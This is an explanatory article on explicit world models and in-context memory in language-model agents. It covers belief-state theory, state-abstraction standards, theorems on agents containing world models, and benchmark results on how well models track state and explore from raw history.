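# Explicit World Models and In-Context Memory in Language-Model Agents

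## What is the difference between remembering what happened and modelling the world?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It receives text about its environment (an observation), replies with an action, and receives a new observation showing the action's effect. The loop ends when the agent completes its task or runs out of steps. The environment can be a text adventure game, a simulated kitchen, a website or a code repository. Software around the model, called the harness, builds each prompt, runs the tools and stores the memory.

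The model retains nothing from one call to the next. Anything the agent needs at step 20 has to be in the prompt at step 20, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Most harnesses simply append every observation and action to a growing text and send the whole text back each time. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern to ReAct, an agent design from 2023. The full record, in order, is called the interaction history, and it serves as the agent's in-context memory when it is kept as text in the prompt.

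Some researchers give the agent an explicit world model, a separate account of the environment, such as a map or a table of objects, which the agent or its harness corrects as evidence arrives. It matters most under partial observability, where no single observation shows everything the agent needs to know. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) builds that condition into its definition of an environment, which has a state that the agent never sees directly, so the agent has to choose its actions from the history.

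### A house with three rooms

Suppose an agent has to open a locked chest in a house with a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom. The key is somewhere in the house, and the agent sees only the room it is in. After six actions its history might look like this.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | You are in the hall. Doors lead west to the kitchen and east to the bedroom. |
| 1 | go east | Bedroom. You see a bed and a chest. A door leads west. |
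| 2 | open chest | The chest is locked. |
| 3 | go west | Hall. Doors lead west and east. |
| 4 | go west | Kitchen. You see a table and a closed drawer. A door leads east. |
| 5 | open drawer | The drawer contains a brass key. |
| 6 | take key | Taken. |

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a record as $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o$ stands for observations and $a$ for actions. The harness appends each new action and observation and changes nothing else, so $h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$.

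The latest observation, "Taken.", is almost useless on its own. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same case. A game may print the same reply after the player takes a blue key or a red apple, and a player in front of a locked blue chest needs to know whether they have already found a blue key. In the house, the right next action is "go east". To infer this from the history, the model has to work out that it is still in the kitchen (step 4, and no move since), that it took the key (steps 5 and 6), that the chest is in the bedroom (step 1) and that the hall lies between the two rooms (step 0).

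A state estimate, a record of how the world is now, puts the results of that work in one place.

| Item | Current state |
|---|---|
| Agent | in the kitchen |
| Brass key | in the agent's hands |
| Chest | in the bedroom, locked, contents unknown |
| Drawer | in the kitchen, open, empty |
| Doors | kitchen – hall – bedroom, running west to east |

The last row is a small map that could be drawn as a graph with three nodes and two edges. The table no longer shows the order of events, but it adds that the drawer is empty, which was not in any of the observations. Whoever maintains the table inferred this and could have been wrong.

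A dynamics model is a record of what actions do. For the house, two rules are enough:

- "Go" plus a direction takes the agent through the door on that side, along with whatever it is carrying.
- "Open chest" opens the chest if the agent is in the same room and has the key. Otherwise the chest stays locked.

The history supports only half of the second rule. Step 2 shows an attempt failing without the key, but the agent has never tried with one. The other half comes from general knowledge about chests, and it remains a guess until the agent gets back to the bedroom. (The brass key might fit something else.)

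Starting from the table, the agent can apply the first rule twice and the second rule once to work out, before acting, that three actions will open the chest. The table goes out of date at almost every step and is useless in the next house, but the rules would probably still hold there.

### Two things called a world model

The literature uses "world model" for both a representation of the current state and the rules for how that state changes. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines it through a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns a distribution over next states. Planning then means querying that function repeatedly to simulate a course of action before committing to it. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, use the term more broadly for the representation that an agent maintains of its task, its environment, its tools and itself. The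 dynamics of the environment are only one of the seven components they list. Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and settles on a definition broad enough to cover structure, state and dynamics.

Control engineers have long treated the two as separate problems. In Zhu's account, an engineer who knows the dynamics but cannot observe the state must infer the present state from the history, which is called filtering or state estimation. The full estimate is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. An engineer who does not know the dynamics must fit a model of them to recorded trajectories, which is called system identification. An agent in an unfamiliar house may face both problems at once.

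A world model need not be explicit. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models, after enough training on predicting the next state of text environments, track the hidden state coherently over long interactions without a table or map outside the network. The gains depended on how well the training data covered the behaviour the models later encountered. Upreti and colleagues find that in current agents such knowledge is scattered across prompts, model weights, databases, tools and controller code, where it is hard to inspect or update. With an explicit model, a developer can open the file and see errors, such as a chest recorded in the wrong room.

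### What the agent cannot see in the standard tests

Experiments on this subject return to a handful of environments, and they differ in what they keep from the agent.

TextWorld, which Côté and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, generates text games much like the house. The agent gets a description of the current room and can check what it is carrying. It does not see the other rooms or the inside of a closed container, and it may not learn that a chest is locked until it tries to open it. Researchers can make the games easier by having them list every object or print the complete state.

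ALFWorld uses the TextWorld engine for household chores such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. The opening observation lists every place the agent can go, and the agent then has to find the object it needs, often by opening drawers and cabinets one after another (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, *ALFWorld*, 2020). In a sample episode from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent starts in the middle of a room that includes an armchair and a coffee table, and must put a pillow in the armchair. It knows the layout from the start but has to find the pillow.

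*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets 30 experiments from the primary-school science curriculum in ten connected locations. The agent sees one location at a time and cannot see inside closed containers. Some properties of objects are hidden too. To learn whether a metal fork conducts electricity, the agent has to wire it into a circuit and see if a bulb lights up. The simulator also moves heat between objects without any action from the agent, so a note of how warm something was ten steps ago may now be false. To keep its state estimate accurate, the agent needs some model of these dynamics as well as a record of what it observed.

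*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) is a grid world with coloured balls, boxes, doors and keys, in which the agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it, while the larger levels are mazes of nine rooms. Some levels have a door that needs a key the instruction never mentions. *BALROG* (2024) uses a version of BabyAI for language models that turns the view into sentences listing each visible object and its location. *Minari* (2026), a library of recorded demonstrations, covers every BabyAI level twice, once with the partial view and once with the whole grid, so researchers can study the same task both ways.

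*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by contrast, shows the agent the entire 64-by-64 grid at every turn but withholds the instructions, rules and goal. The agent has to act to find out what its keys do and what counts as winning. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, objects that many tasks of this sort are "effectively fully observable" and so do not test whether an agent can keep track of things out of sight. That seems right, but memory can still help there. Zhu points out that past transitions help to identify the dynamics of an unknown environment even when its state is fully visible. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests dynamics models and ALFWorld mostly tests state estimates, so a method that does well on one may not help much on the other.

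### Beside the history or in place of it

A prompt can include an explicit model alongside the history or in place of it. Both designs go by names like "structured memory", so they are easy to confuse, but they fail differently.

Potapov's note-taking agent is an example of adding. Before each move, the model writes down what it has explored and what it plans to do, and these notes stay in the prompt as part of the message history. StateAct, a 2025 method that Chittepu and colleagues discuss, likewise has the model restate its goal and current state at every step.

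Chittepu and colleagues replace the agent's raw history with a state $s_t = \phi(s_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$, where $\phi$ is an ordinary Python program that computes the new state from the old state, the new observation and the last action. From the first step onward, the model sees only $s_t$ and the task instruction. In *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), a separate module calculates the probability of each hidden state, and the model receives those probabilities but not the history.

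If the update after step 1 in the house fails to record where the chest is, an agent that still has its history can reread step 1. An agent that has only the table must search the house again, and it has no way to tell that it once knew. Chittepu and colleagues chose a deterministic program partly because a random error would carry through every later state once the history is gone. Adding notes to the history instead of replacing it makes the prompt longer, and the notes and log can contradict each other. It also makes comparisons harder to interpret, since an agent that writes notes usually makes an extra model call to write them, and any gain could come from the extra reasoning.

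Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, tested an intermediate design in which coding agents keep the complete record in a file outside the prompt and search it with their own tools. This keeps the prompt short without discarding anything, but the design includes no state estimate.

### Is the history enough?

One intuition is that the history already contains everything, and that a capable model can read it. The first half is hard to dispute, because everything a state estimate includes about this particular house came from the history, so the estimate cannot hold more evidence than the history does. Chittepu and colleagues call the history "sufficient by construction", meaning that it loses nothing the agent needs. Chattopadhayay and Halder, who want to withhold the history from the model, agree.

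The second half is an empirical claim that Peng, among others, defends. Peng gave three models 152 questions about one long conversation and compared the full text with Mem0, a system that extracts facts in advance and retrieves a selection for each question. The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better with Mem0 (78% correct against 74%). GPT-6 Luna did much worse with it (80% against 92%), and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% either way. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 84% when it answered from facts that GPT-4o-mini had extracted, because it could not recover what GPT-4o-mini had left out. The test covered one conversation, with one run per condition. The models answered questions about a finished record and did not have to act, or notice that the world had changed since an early line was written.

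Results from tasks closer to acting point the same way, though less clearly. *AMA-Bench* (2026) compared memory systems with a plain long prompt across six families of agent tasks, and the long prompt was often the best. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark in which keeping recent history in the prompt beat several purpose-built memory designs. But *AMA-Bench* also found that increasing model size from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters raised scores by only 0.038 on average, while changing the memory system changed them by as much as 0.45.

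Potapov takes the opposite view, that a text log is a poor way to track state, however complete it is. Potapov argues that next-token prediction rewards a model for extracting whatever it needs for the next output, but not for maintaining a stable picture of what is true. To test this, Potapov built mazes with a key, a treasure chest and an exit, where the agent learns about walls only by bumping into them. On a hard set of small mazes, GPT-5.5 solved about 30% from the raw history and 60% when it also wrote notes. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 40% to 70%. Everything in the notes followed from the history, so Potapov concludes that the models were not working it out internally. The figures come from a few runs, and the extra call for note-taking could instead explain the gains. Four lighter models scored zero on the same mazes even with notes.

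Others object to particular features of the log. *NeSyFS* (2026) argues that full histories mix the signals that matter with incidental detail. *PABU* (2026) faults the data that agents learn from, which usually has a single success label for a whole episode and doesn't mark which lines were useful. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that two histories can support the same conclusion about the hidden state but differ in order, length or formatting, and that a language model may then act differently on them. In the house, visiting the kitchen before the bedroom, rather than after it, could produce the same table but a different log.

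The two sides disagree about whether the model will reliably work out the current state from the history at every step, not about what the history contains. Even a model that works out the state may not use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models increasing numbers of worked examples of a task that required inferring an unfamiliar world from observations. Performance rose, but the information about that world that the researchers could read from the models' internal activations stayed the same. The examples seem to have taught the models to use a representation they had already built.

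## Can a compact state replace the full history in theory?

It can, provided the agent knows how its world works. Control theorists established this long before anyone built a language-model agent. Their standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe one with six ingredients:

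- $S$, the possible states of the world. In the house, a state fixes where the agent and the key are and whether the chest is locked.
- $A$, the actions.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward, for instance 1 for opening the chest.
- $\Omega$, the possible observations.
- $O(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

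"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never sees the state itself. It tries to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less.

### Updating a belief

In symbols, the belief state is $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, credit the idea to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). After taking action $a_t$ and observing $o_{t+1}$, the agent updates the belief in two steps. It first predicts what the action has done to the world:

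$$\bar b_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

It then multiplies each prediction by the probability of seeing $o_{t+1}$ in that state, and rescales so that the total is 1:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{O(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t)\, \bar b_{t+1}(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o_{t+1} \mid s'', a_t)\, \bar b_{t+1}(s'')}$$

Suppose a key is in room A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and the agent can look in any room at each step. A look in the right room fails to find the key with probability 1/5, and a look in a wrong room always fails. The key doesn't move, so the prediction step doesn't change these probabilities.

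| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a look in A fails | 1/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Product (total 11/15) | 1/15 | 5/15 | 5/15 |
| Belief after a failed look in A | 1/11 | 5/11 | 5/11 |
| Chance that a look in B fails | 1 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Product (total 7/11) | 1/11 | 1/11 | 5/11 |
| Belief after a further failed look in B | 1/7 | 1/7 | 5/7 |

The agent has not looked in C at all, yet its probability has more than doubled.

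Every failed look multiplies that room's weight by 1/5, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. After $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ failed looks,

$$b(A) = \frac{5^{-n_A}}{5^{-n_A} + 5^{-n_B} + 5^{-n_C}}$$

and likewise for the other rooms. Three counts are therefore sufficient, and the agent can forget the order in which it looked. After 20 failed looks there are about 3.5 billion possible orders but only 231 possible sets of counts. The belief is more compact still. One failed look each in A and B gives the same probabilities as two each in A and B plus one in C.

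The counts are enough only because the key does not move. Suppose that between looks somebody moves it half the time, to one of the other two rooms at random. A failed look in A and then one in B now leaves A at 38%, B at 10% and C at 51%, while the opposite order swaps the figures for A and B. An agent that kept only the counts could not tell which room it had checked more recently. The belief remains correct because the prediction step accounts for the moves. That step is easy to forget, and Chattopadhayay and Halder admit that an earlier version of their algorithm left it out.

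Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent moves along a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the only one that looks different. When the agent tries to step east, it moves east 90% of the time and west otherwise, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. It starts in one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely. If it tries to step east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, the probability that it is in the rightmost square rises from 33% to 45% and then to 74%. The agent can update these probabilities because it knows how its steps usually turn out, even though every square it has seen looks the same.

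### Why the belief is enough

With one action left, the best choice is the one that maximises $\sum_s b(s) R(s, a)$, which depends on the history only through $b$. With two actions left, the agent must also consider what it may observe after the first and what it will then believe. The current belief fixes the probability of each observation, and the update rule turns each observation into a new belief, so this choice also depends only on $b$. The same holds for any number of steps. Kaelbling and colleagues can therefore treat the problem as an ordinary, fully observable decision process whose states are beliefs.

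The most probable state alone is not generally enough to choose the best action. After the two failed looks above, that state is "the key is in C". Ten more failed looks in A and B would not change that, but they would raise the probability of C from 5/7 to almost 1. If each look reduced the agent's reward, or if the agent could demolish only one wall, it might act differently in the two cases. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point about a lost robot, which may do better to read a sign than to act on its best guess.

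The guarantee depends on a correct model. In the process over beliefs, the reward is the average of $R$ under the belief, so the agent appears to earn reward for believing that things are going well. This is harmless when the belief comes from the true $T$ and $O$, because its probabilities match the real frequencies. An agent in an unfamiliar house does not have the true $T$ and $O$, and a belief from a bad model can assign high probability to the wrong state.

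The method also needs a list of all the states, which can be far too long to store. Thirty objects that could each be in any of ten places have $10^{30}$ arrangements. Even with the list, choosing optimal actions is very hard. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite results that exact planning is PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps (at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory) and that no algorithm solves the general problem over an infinite number. So a sufficient compact state exists in theory, but in most environments an agent will have to use a cruder one.

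### Where a gain can come from

A state estimate cannot hold more information about the true state than the history it comes from. Liu and colleagues model the true state $s_t$, the history $h_t$ and a written summary $m_t$ as a chain, $s_t \to h_t \to m_t$, in which the world affects the summary only through the history. By the data processing inequality, $I(s_t; m_t) \le I(s_t; h_t)$, where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. The belief state reaches this limit, while a lossy summary falls short of it.

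A summary can still seem more informative than the history it replaces. "The key is in C" is shorter and more definite than a list of failed looks, but after the two looks above it would be wrong two times in seven. An agent that read only this summary would have no reason to go back to A.

If an agent does better with an explicit state than with its full history, the gain has to come from something other than extra evidence about this particular world. The state may save computation. A model that reads "two failed looks in A, one in B" does not have to find those looks among fifty other lines and count them. The state may also remove distraction, since those fifty lines could influence the choice of action for reasons unrelated to the key. It may also cost less, so the same budget allows more steps or a stronger model.

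The update rule can also contain knowledge that is not in the log, such as the 80% figure. If a programmer builds that figure into one agent's update rule and another agent sees only the log, the first agent has an advantage that has little to do with how it stores information. Chattopadhayay and Halder's external module receives $T$ and $O$ in advance, as do the classical planners in their comparison. A fair test would give the history-reading agent the same numbers.

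The inequality concerns the complete history. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that when a harness truncates a long log to fit it into the prompt, a state that the agent has updated from the start can hold facts missing from the prompt. The state then adds information relative to the truncated log, but not relative to the complete history.

### Weaker standards of sufficiency

A belief state keeps everything relevant to every possible reward. An agent with one job can usually discard more. Chittepu and colleagues build on a classification by Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, which sorts compact states by what they preserve:

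- A state that preserves the model merges two situations only if every action has the same expected reward in both and leads to the same merged situations with the same probabilities.
- A state that preserves values merges situations in which every action is worth the same in the long run. Imagine a box that always yields one gem, and another that yields two gems or none with equal odds. If the agent only wants to sell what it finds, opening either box is worth the same, though the outcomes differ.
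- A state that preserves the policy merges situations in which the agent would choose the same action. With the key in hand, an agent one room west of the chest and an agent two rooms west of it should both go east.

Each standard allows more merging than the one before it. However, preserving only the policy can fail when the agent has to update its state. Whether the agent has failed to find the object in A once or twice, the best next look is in B or C, so a note that recorded only where to look next would merge the two cases. If looks in B and C then fail as well, the agent that looked once in A should consider all three rooms equally likely, while the agent that looked twice should still avoid A. A usable state must contain enough to compute the next state as well as the next action.

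Chittepu and colleagues set an even weaker requirement, that the agent succeed about as often with the compact state as with the history. They compare it with two stricter standards. The middle one also counts an improvement in success rate as a deviation, and the strictest requires the agent to choose nearly the same actions, with nearly the same probabilities, at every step. They prove that the loss in success rate is at most the sum of the differences in action probabilities across steps. If those differ by 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the success rate can fall by at most 0.2. Any state that meets the strictest standard at a given tolerance therefore meets the weakest one too, so the smallest state that meets the weakest standard is no larger than the smallest that meets the strictest.

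Their standard suits language models because a developer can measure success without knowing $T$ or $O$ and without access to the model's internals. But it applies only to one model on one set of tasks. A state sufficient for a model that can fill gaps from general knowledge may be insufficient for a weaker one, and it may stop being sufficient when the tasks change.

Other work allows a small error from the start. Chittepu and colleagues describe the approximate information states of Subramanian and colleagues (2022) as summaries that an agent can update step by step and that roughly preserve what planning requires. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines a variant with a precise error limit. For any history and action, it compares the set of possible pairs of next cost and next compact state given the full history with the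 set given only the current compact state. Every point in each set must lie within $\epsilon$ of some point in the other. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves that a strategy planned on such states loses only a bounded amount of performance. This is reassuring for a summary with small errors, but it helps only if someone can establish $\epsilon$, which is difficult when the summary is a paragraph of English.

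### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Belief states can support optimal action, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) notes that the classical results do not show that agents need them. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at enough goals must have an internal model.

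They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees the state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the hall, then open the drawer", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent is any fixed rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. It counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, it succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

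$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can turn left first and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and succeed if it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent turns right at $k = 50$ and left at $k = 90$. An observer who tries every $k$ and records only the first move will see the switch near 70, and can therefore estimate the door's probability of opening without pushing it. For goals of depth 101, the formula limits the error in this estimate to about 0.06 if the agent is perfect, and to 0.09 if it succeeds only half as often as a perfect agent.

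The result requires agents that pursue long-term goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Full competence at every goal is also a strong assumption, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no uniform guarantee of this kind can hold for general agents across all goals. It instead recovers each transition from competence at goals that concern that transition. The assumption may matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, but their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error.

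### When the agent cannot see the state

The betting argument is harder to apply under partial observability, because the agent may not know whether it is pushing the same door again. A 2026 extension by Goyal and Yadav, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, addresses this by letting the world return to its starting point. A tester can repeat the same actions after each reset until the same history recurs, then test the agent from there. Goyal and Yadav conclude that any agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a model of what it will observe. Waiting for an exact repeat can take very long. If each observation had an even chance of matching, a ten-step history would recur about once in a thousand resets. They show that accepting histories that lead to nearly the same belief saves exponentially many trials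 and adds only a small error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does not require resets and also allows the agent to act at random. The failure rate $\delta$ must then be below one half, since an agent that decides each bet by coin toss already does at least half as well as possible and reveals nothing. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" because it holds even if every state looks identical. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until the required visits have happened, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav's conclusion, which concerns only what the agent will observe, seems closer to what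 a language-model agent needs.

Nayebi proves that an agent loses performance when its memory merges histories that call for different bets. The loss grows with how often the memory merges such histories and how far apart the right bets are. For example, suppose an event is 90% likely after one history and 10% likely after another, and the agent's memory is identical in both cases. The agent has to place the same bet on the event both times, so it wins half the time on average, while an agent with a better memory would win 90% of the time. However well it uses its memory, it loses 44% of the achievable success. The theorem does not rule out merging histories that the tasks never require the agent to tell apart.

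### Why the model need not be explicit

None of these results requires a table, a map or a file. Richens and colleagues make no assumption about the agent's architecture or training. The "world model" in their theorem is an estimate that an observer can compute from the agent's choices. They state that they prove this model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. A language model that rereads its whole log at every step also maps histories and goals to actions, so the theorem would apply to it, if it were competent enough, as it does to an agent with a database. Nayebi's result limits which histories a memory may merge, and the full log satisfies that limit because it merges none.

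Richens and colleagues argue that if an agent has to learn the dynamics anyway, its designers may as well build an explicit model, which would make planning, interpretation and safety checks easier. This is a sensible engineering argument, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives no reason to think that an agent would perform better with its knowledge written down.

The theorem also assumes a competent agent, and an agent that has just entered an unfamiliar house is not yet competent there. Its weights may contain plenty about doors and drawers in general, but they cannot contain the probability that this particular door will stick, so the agent has to learn that from its own observations.

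## How well do language models track the world from raw history alone?

A model that has only its interaction history must infer the current state of the world, and theory does not settle how well today's models do this. The most detailed test is *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which let models explore simulated rooms and then asked them where everything was.

### Exploring rooms and reading about them

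Each of the 100 scenes has three connected rooms of six by six cells, with four objects in each room. The agent starts at a random position. It knows the number of rooms and the names of the twelve objects, but not where the objects are. At each step it can go to an object it sees, turn in place, or observe what lies within a 90-degree field of view. It decides when to stop exploring, up to a limit of 20 steps. It then answers nine kinds of questions. Some are about routes, such as what the agent would see after a given series of moves. Others require knowing the whole layout, such as the coordinates of every object.

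Every scene has a text version and an image version with the same layout. In the text version, an observation reads like "chair is front-left and near", where each term stands for a range of angles or distances. In the image version, the agent gets a rendered picture.

An agent can fail because it explored badly or because it misread what it found. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models logs from scripted explorers. In the image version, the explorer looks in all four directions, goes through a door, and repeats this until it has seen every room. In the text version, it also tracks which cells each object could still occupy. It goes wherever it can best narrow down the position of the object it is least sure about, and leaves a room only when it has determined every object's position there.

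| Average score (%) | Text, scripted log | Text, own exploration | Images, scripted log | Images, own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 57.1 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 81.5 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.6 | 65.9 | 43.1 | 29.6 |
| People | – | 86.7 | – | 96.4 |

The human figures come from three people, who explored five text scenes and five image scenes. With protractors and compasses, they reached 99% on both text and images. GPT-5.2 did better from the scripted text log than the people did without tools, but the people had to explore for themselves. Images were much harder than text for every model but easier than text for the people.

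In the text version, GPT-5.2 scored 18 points lower and Gemini 3 Pro five points lower after exploring for themselves than with the thorough script's logs. The script probably made more observations than the models did, which could explain part of the gap. But Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler script in the text version, where it needs only about nine steps. With its logs, GPT-5.2 scored 83.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.7%, still higher than after their own longer explorations of 11.4 and 13.5 steps.

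GPT-5.2 tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one, leaving the current room half explored, and it often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned a room before moving on. Zhang and colleagues measured the difference with a score for how far the agent's observations had narrowed down the objects' positions:

$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 C_i}{N \log_2 M}$$

$N$ is the number of objects, $M$ the number of cells possible for each object at the start (400 in these maps), and $C_i$ the number still possible for object $i$. An agent that has narrowed every object to 20 cells scores 0.5, and one that has located every object scores 1. GPT-5.2 gained information quickly at first, then levelled off below both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model matched the script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gathered more information than GPT-5.2 but answered fewer questions correctly,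 so it must have lost more of that information when reading its history.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-directed exploration hurts performance more in larger environments. Their results support this for GPT-5.2, whose performance gap in the text version grew from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four. But Gemini 3 Pro's gap shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5 in the text version and grew only in the image version.

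### Wandering over old ground

Poor exploration could itself be a tracking failure, because an agent that doesn't know which places it has visited can only choose a new one by luck. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, using grid maps with hidden tasks. When the agent enters a cell, it learns which neighbouring cells it can go to and whether the cell it is in holds a task. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so general knowledge doesn't help. Some tasks can only be done after others, so an agent that finds one too early has to remember where it was and come back.

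Park and colleagues wanted to count mistakes without deciding in advance what the best strategy was. At each step they work out which destinations would be useful:

- If no known task is ready to complete, the agent should head for a cell it has not visited.
- If the goal task is ready, the agent should go there.
- If other tasks are ready and the agent has visited every cell, it should go to one of those tasks.
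- If other tasks are ready and some cells are still unvisited, either kind of destination will do.

A move that brings the agent no closer to any useful destination is an error. This rule would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two equally good destinations, since every move brings it closer to one of them. When there are several destinations, Park and colleagues also compute a staleness score for the moves since the agent last made progress, $S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$. It counts the loops the agent has closed ($c_t$), its passes along the same edge beyond the second ($e_t$) and its visits to the same cell beyond the second ($n_t$). Any move that raises the score is also an error. An agent that steps up from the middle of a corridor, back, down and back again commits its first error on the fourth move, when it enters the middle cell for the third time. An error counts as an exploration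 error in the first of the four situations, an exploitation error in the second and third, and both in the fourth.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success ($R^2 = 0.947$), while exploitation errors accounted for under 1%. Park and colleagues point out that this partly follows from the task's design, because an agent cannot complete tasks it has never found, and an agent that finds few tasks has few chances to make exploitation errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every map, though Gemini 3.1 Pro kept exploring more in the second half of its episodes.

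At every turn, Park and colleagues then gave two weaker models a summary that a simple program compiled from the observations so far. It listed the visited cells, the reachable cells not yet visited, the obstacles, and the tasks that were ready. The agent could have derived every item from its own history. With the summary, GPT-4.1 solved 25 of 27 episodes, up from 17, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite solved 24, up from 14. Both made over 80% fewer exploration errors, and their successful runs were more than a quarter shorter. The program did inference that these two models had evidently not been doing reliably themselves, including working out from the dependencies between tasks which ones were ready. The test shows little about the models that already solved every map without help.

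Training on tasks can make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a crafting game with no task and counted how many important objects, places and states they discovered. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% of them on average. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, it found 18.8%.

### Maps that drift

Exploration explains only part of the errors in *Theory of Space*, since the models also made mistakes with complete logs. To see where these mistakes came from, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write out a JSON map at every step, with the position and facing direction of each object seen so far, relative to the starting point.

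The correctness of the final map is the average of three scores: how close the positions are, how many pairs of objects have the right direction from one to the other, and how many objects face the right way. The position score is

$$\frac{K}{N}\, e^{-\mathrm{RMSE}/L}$$

where $K$ of the $N$ objects appear on the map, RMSE is the typical error in their positions, and $L$ is the objects' typical distance from the starting point. A map that shows every object and scores 75%, about what both models achieved in text, has a typical error of a little under 30% of that distance.

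Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the map stayed correct. At every step, for each object the agent had seen earlier, they tested whether its recorded position was at least as accurate as on the previous map. They define the map's stability as the share of these tests that passed.

| (%) | Final map correctness | Position accuracy when first seen | Stability of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
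| GPT-5.2, text | 80.0 | 86.8 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 81.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2, images | 32.2 | 72.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 52.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

Nothing moves during this phase, so an accurate record should never get worse, but in the text version it had done so in about a third of the checks. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models often overwrite correct facts with wrong ones may be too strong, because the test counts even a tiny loss of accuracy as a failure, and a model that produces a new map at every step will vary somewhat in how it writes down the same belief. In the image version, the models were also often wrong from the start. When an object first came into view, GPT-5.2 got its facing direction right only 33.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 43.8%.

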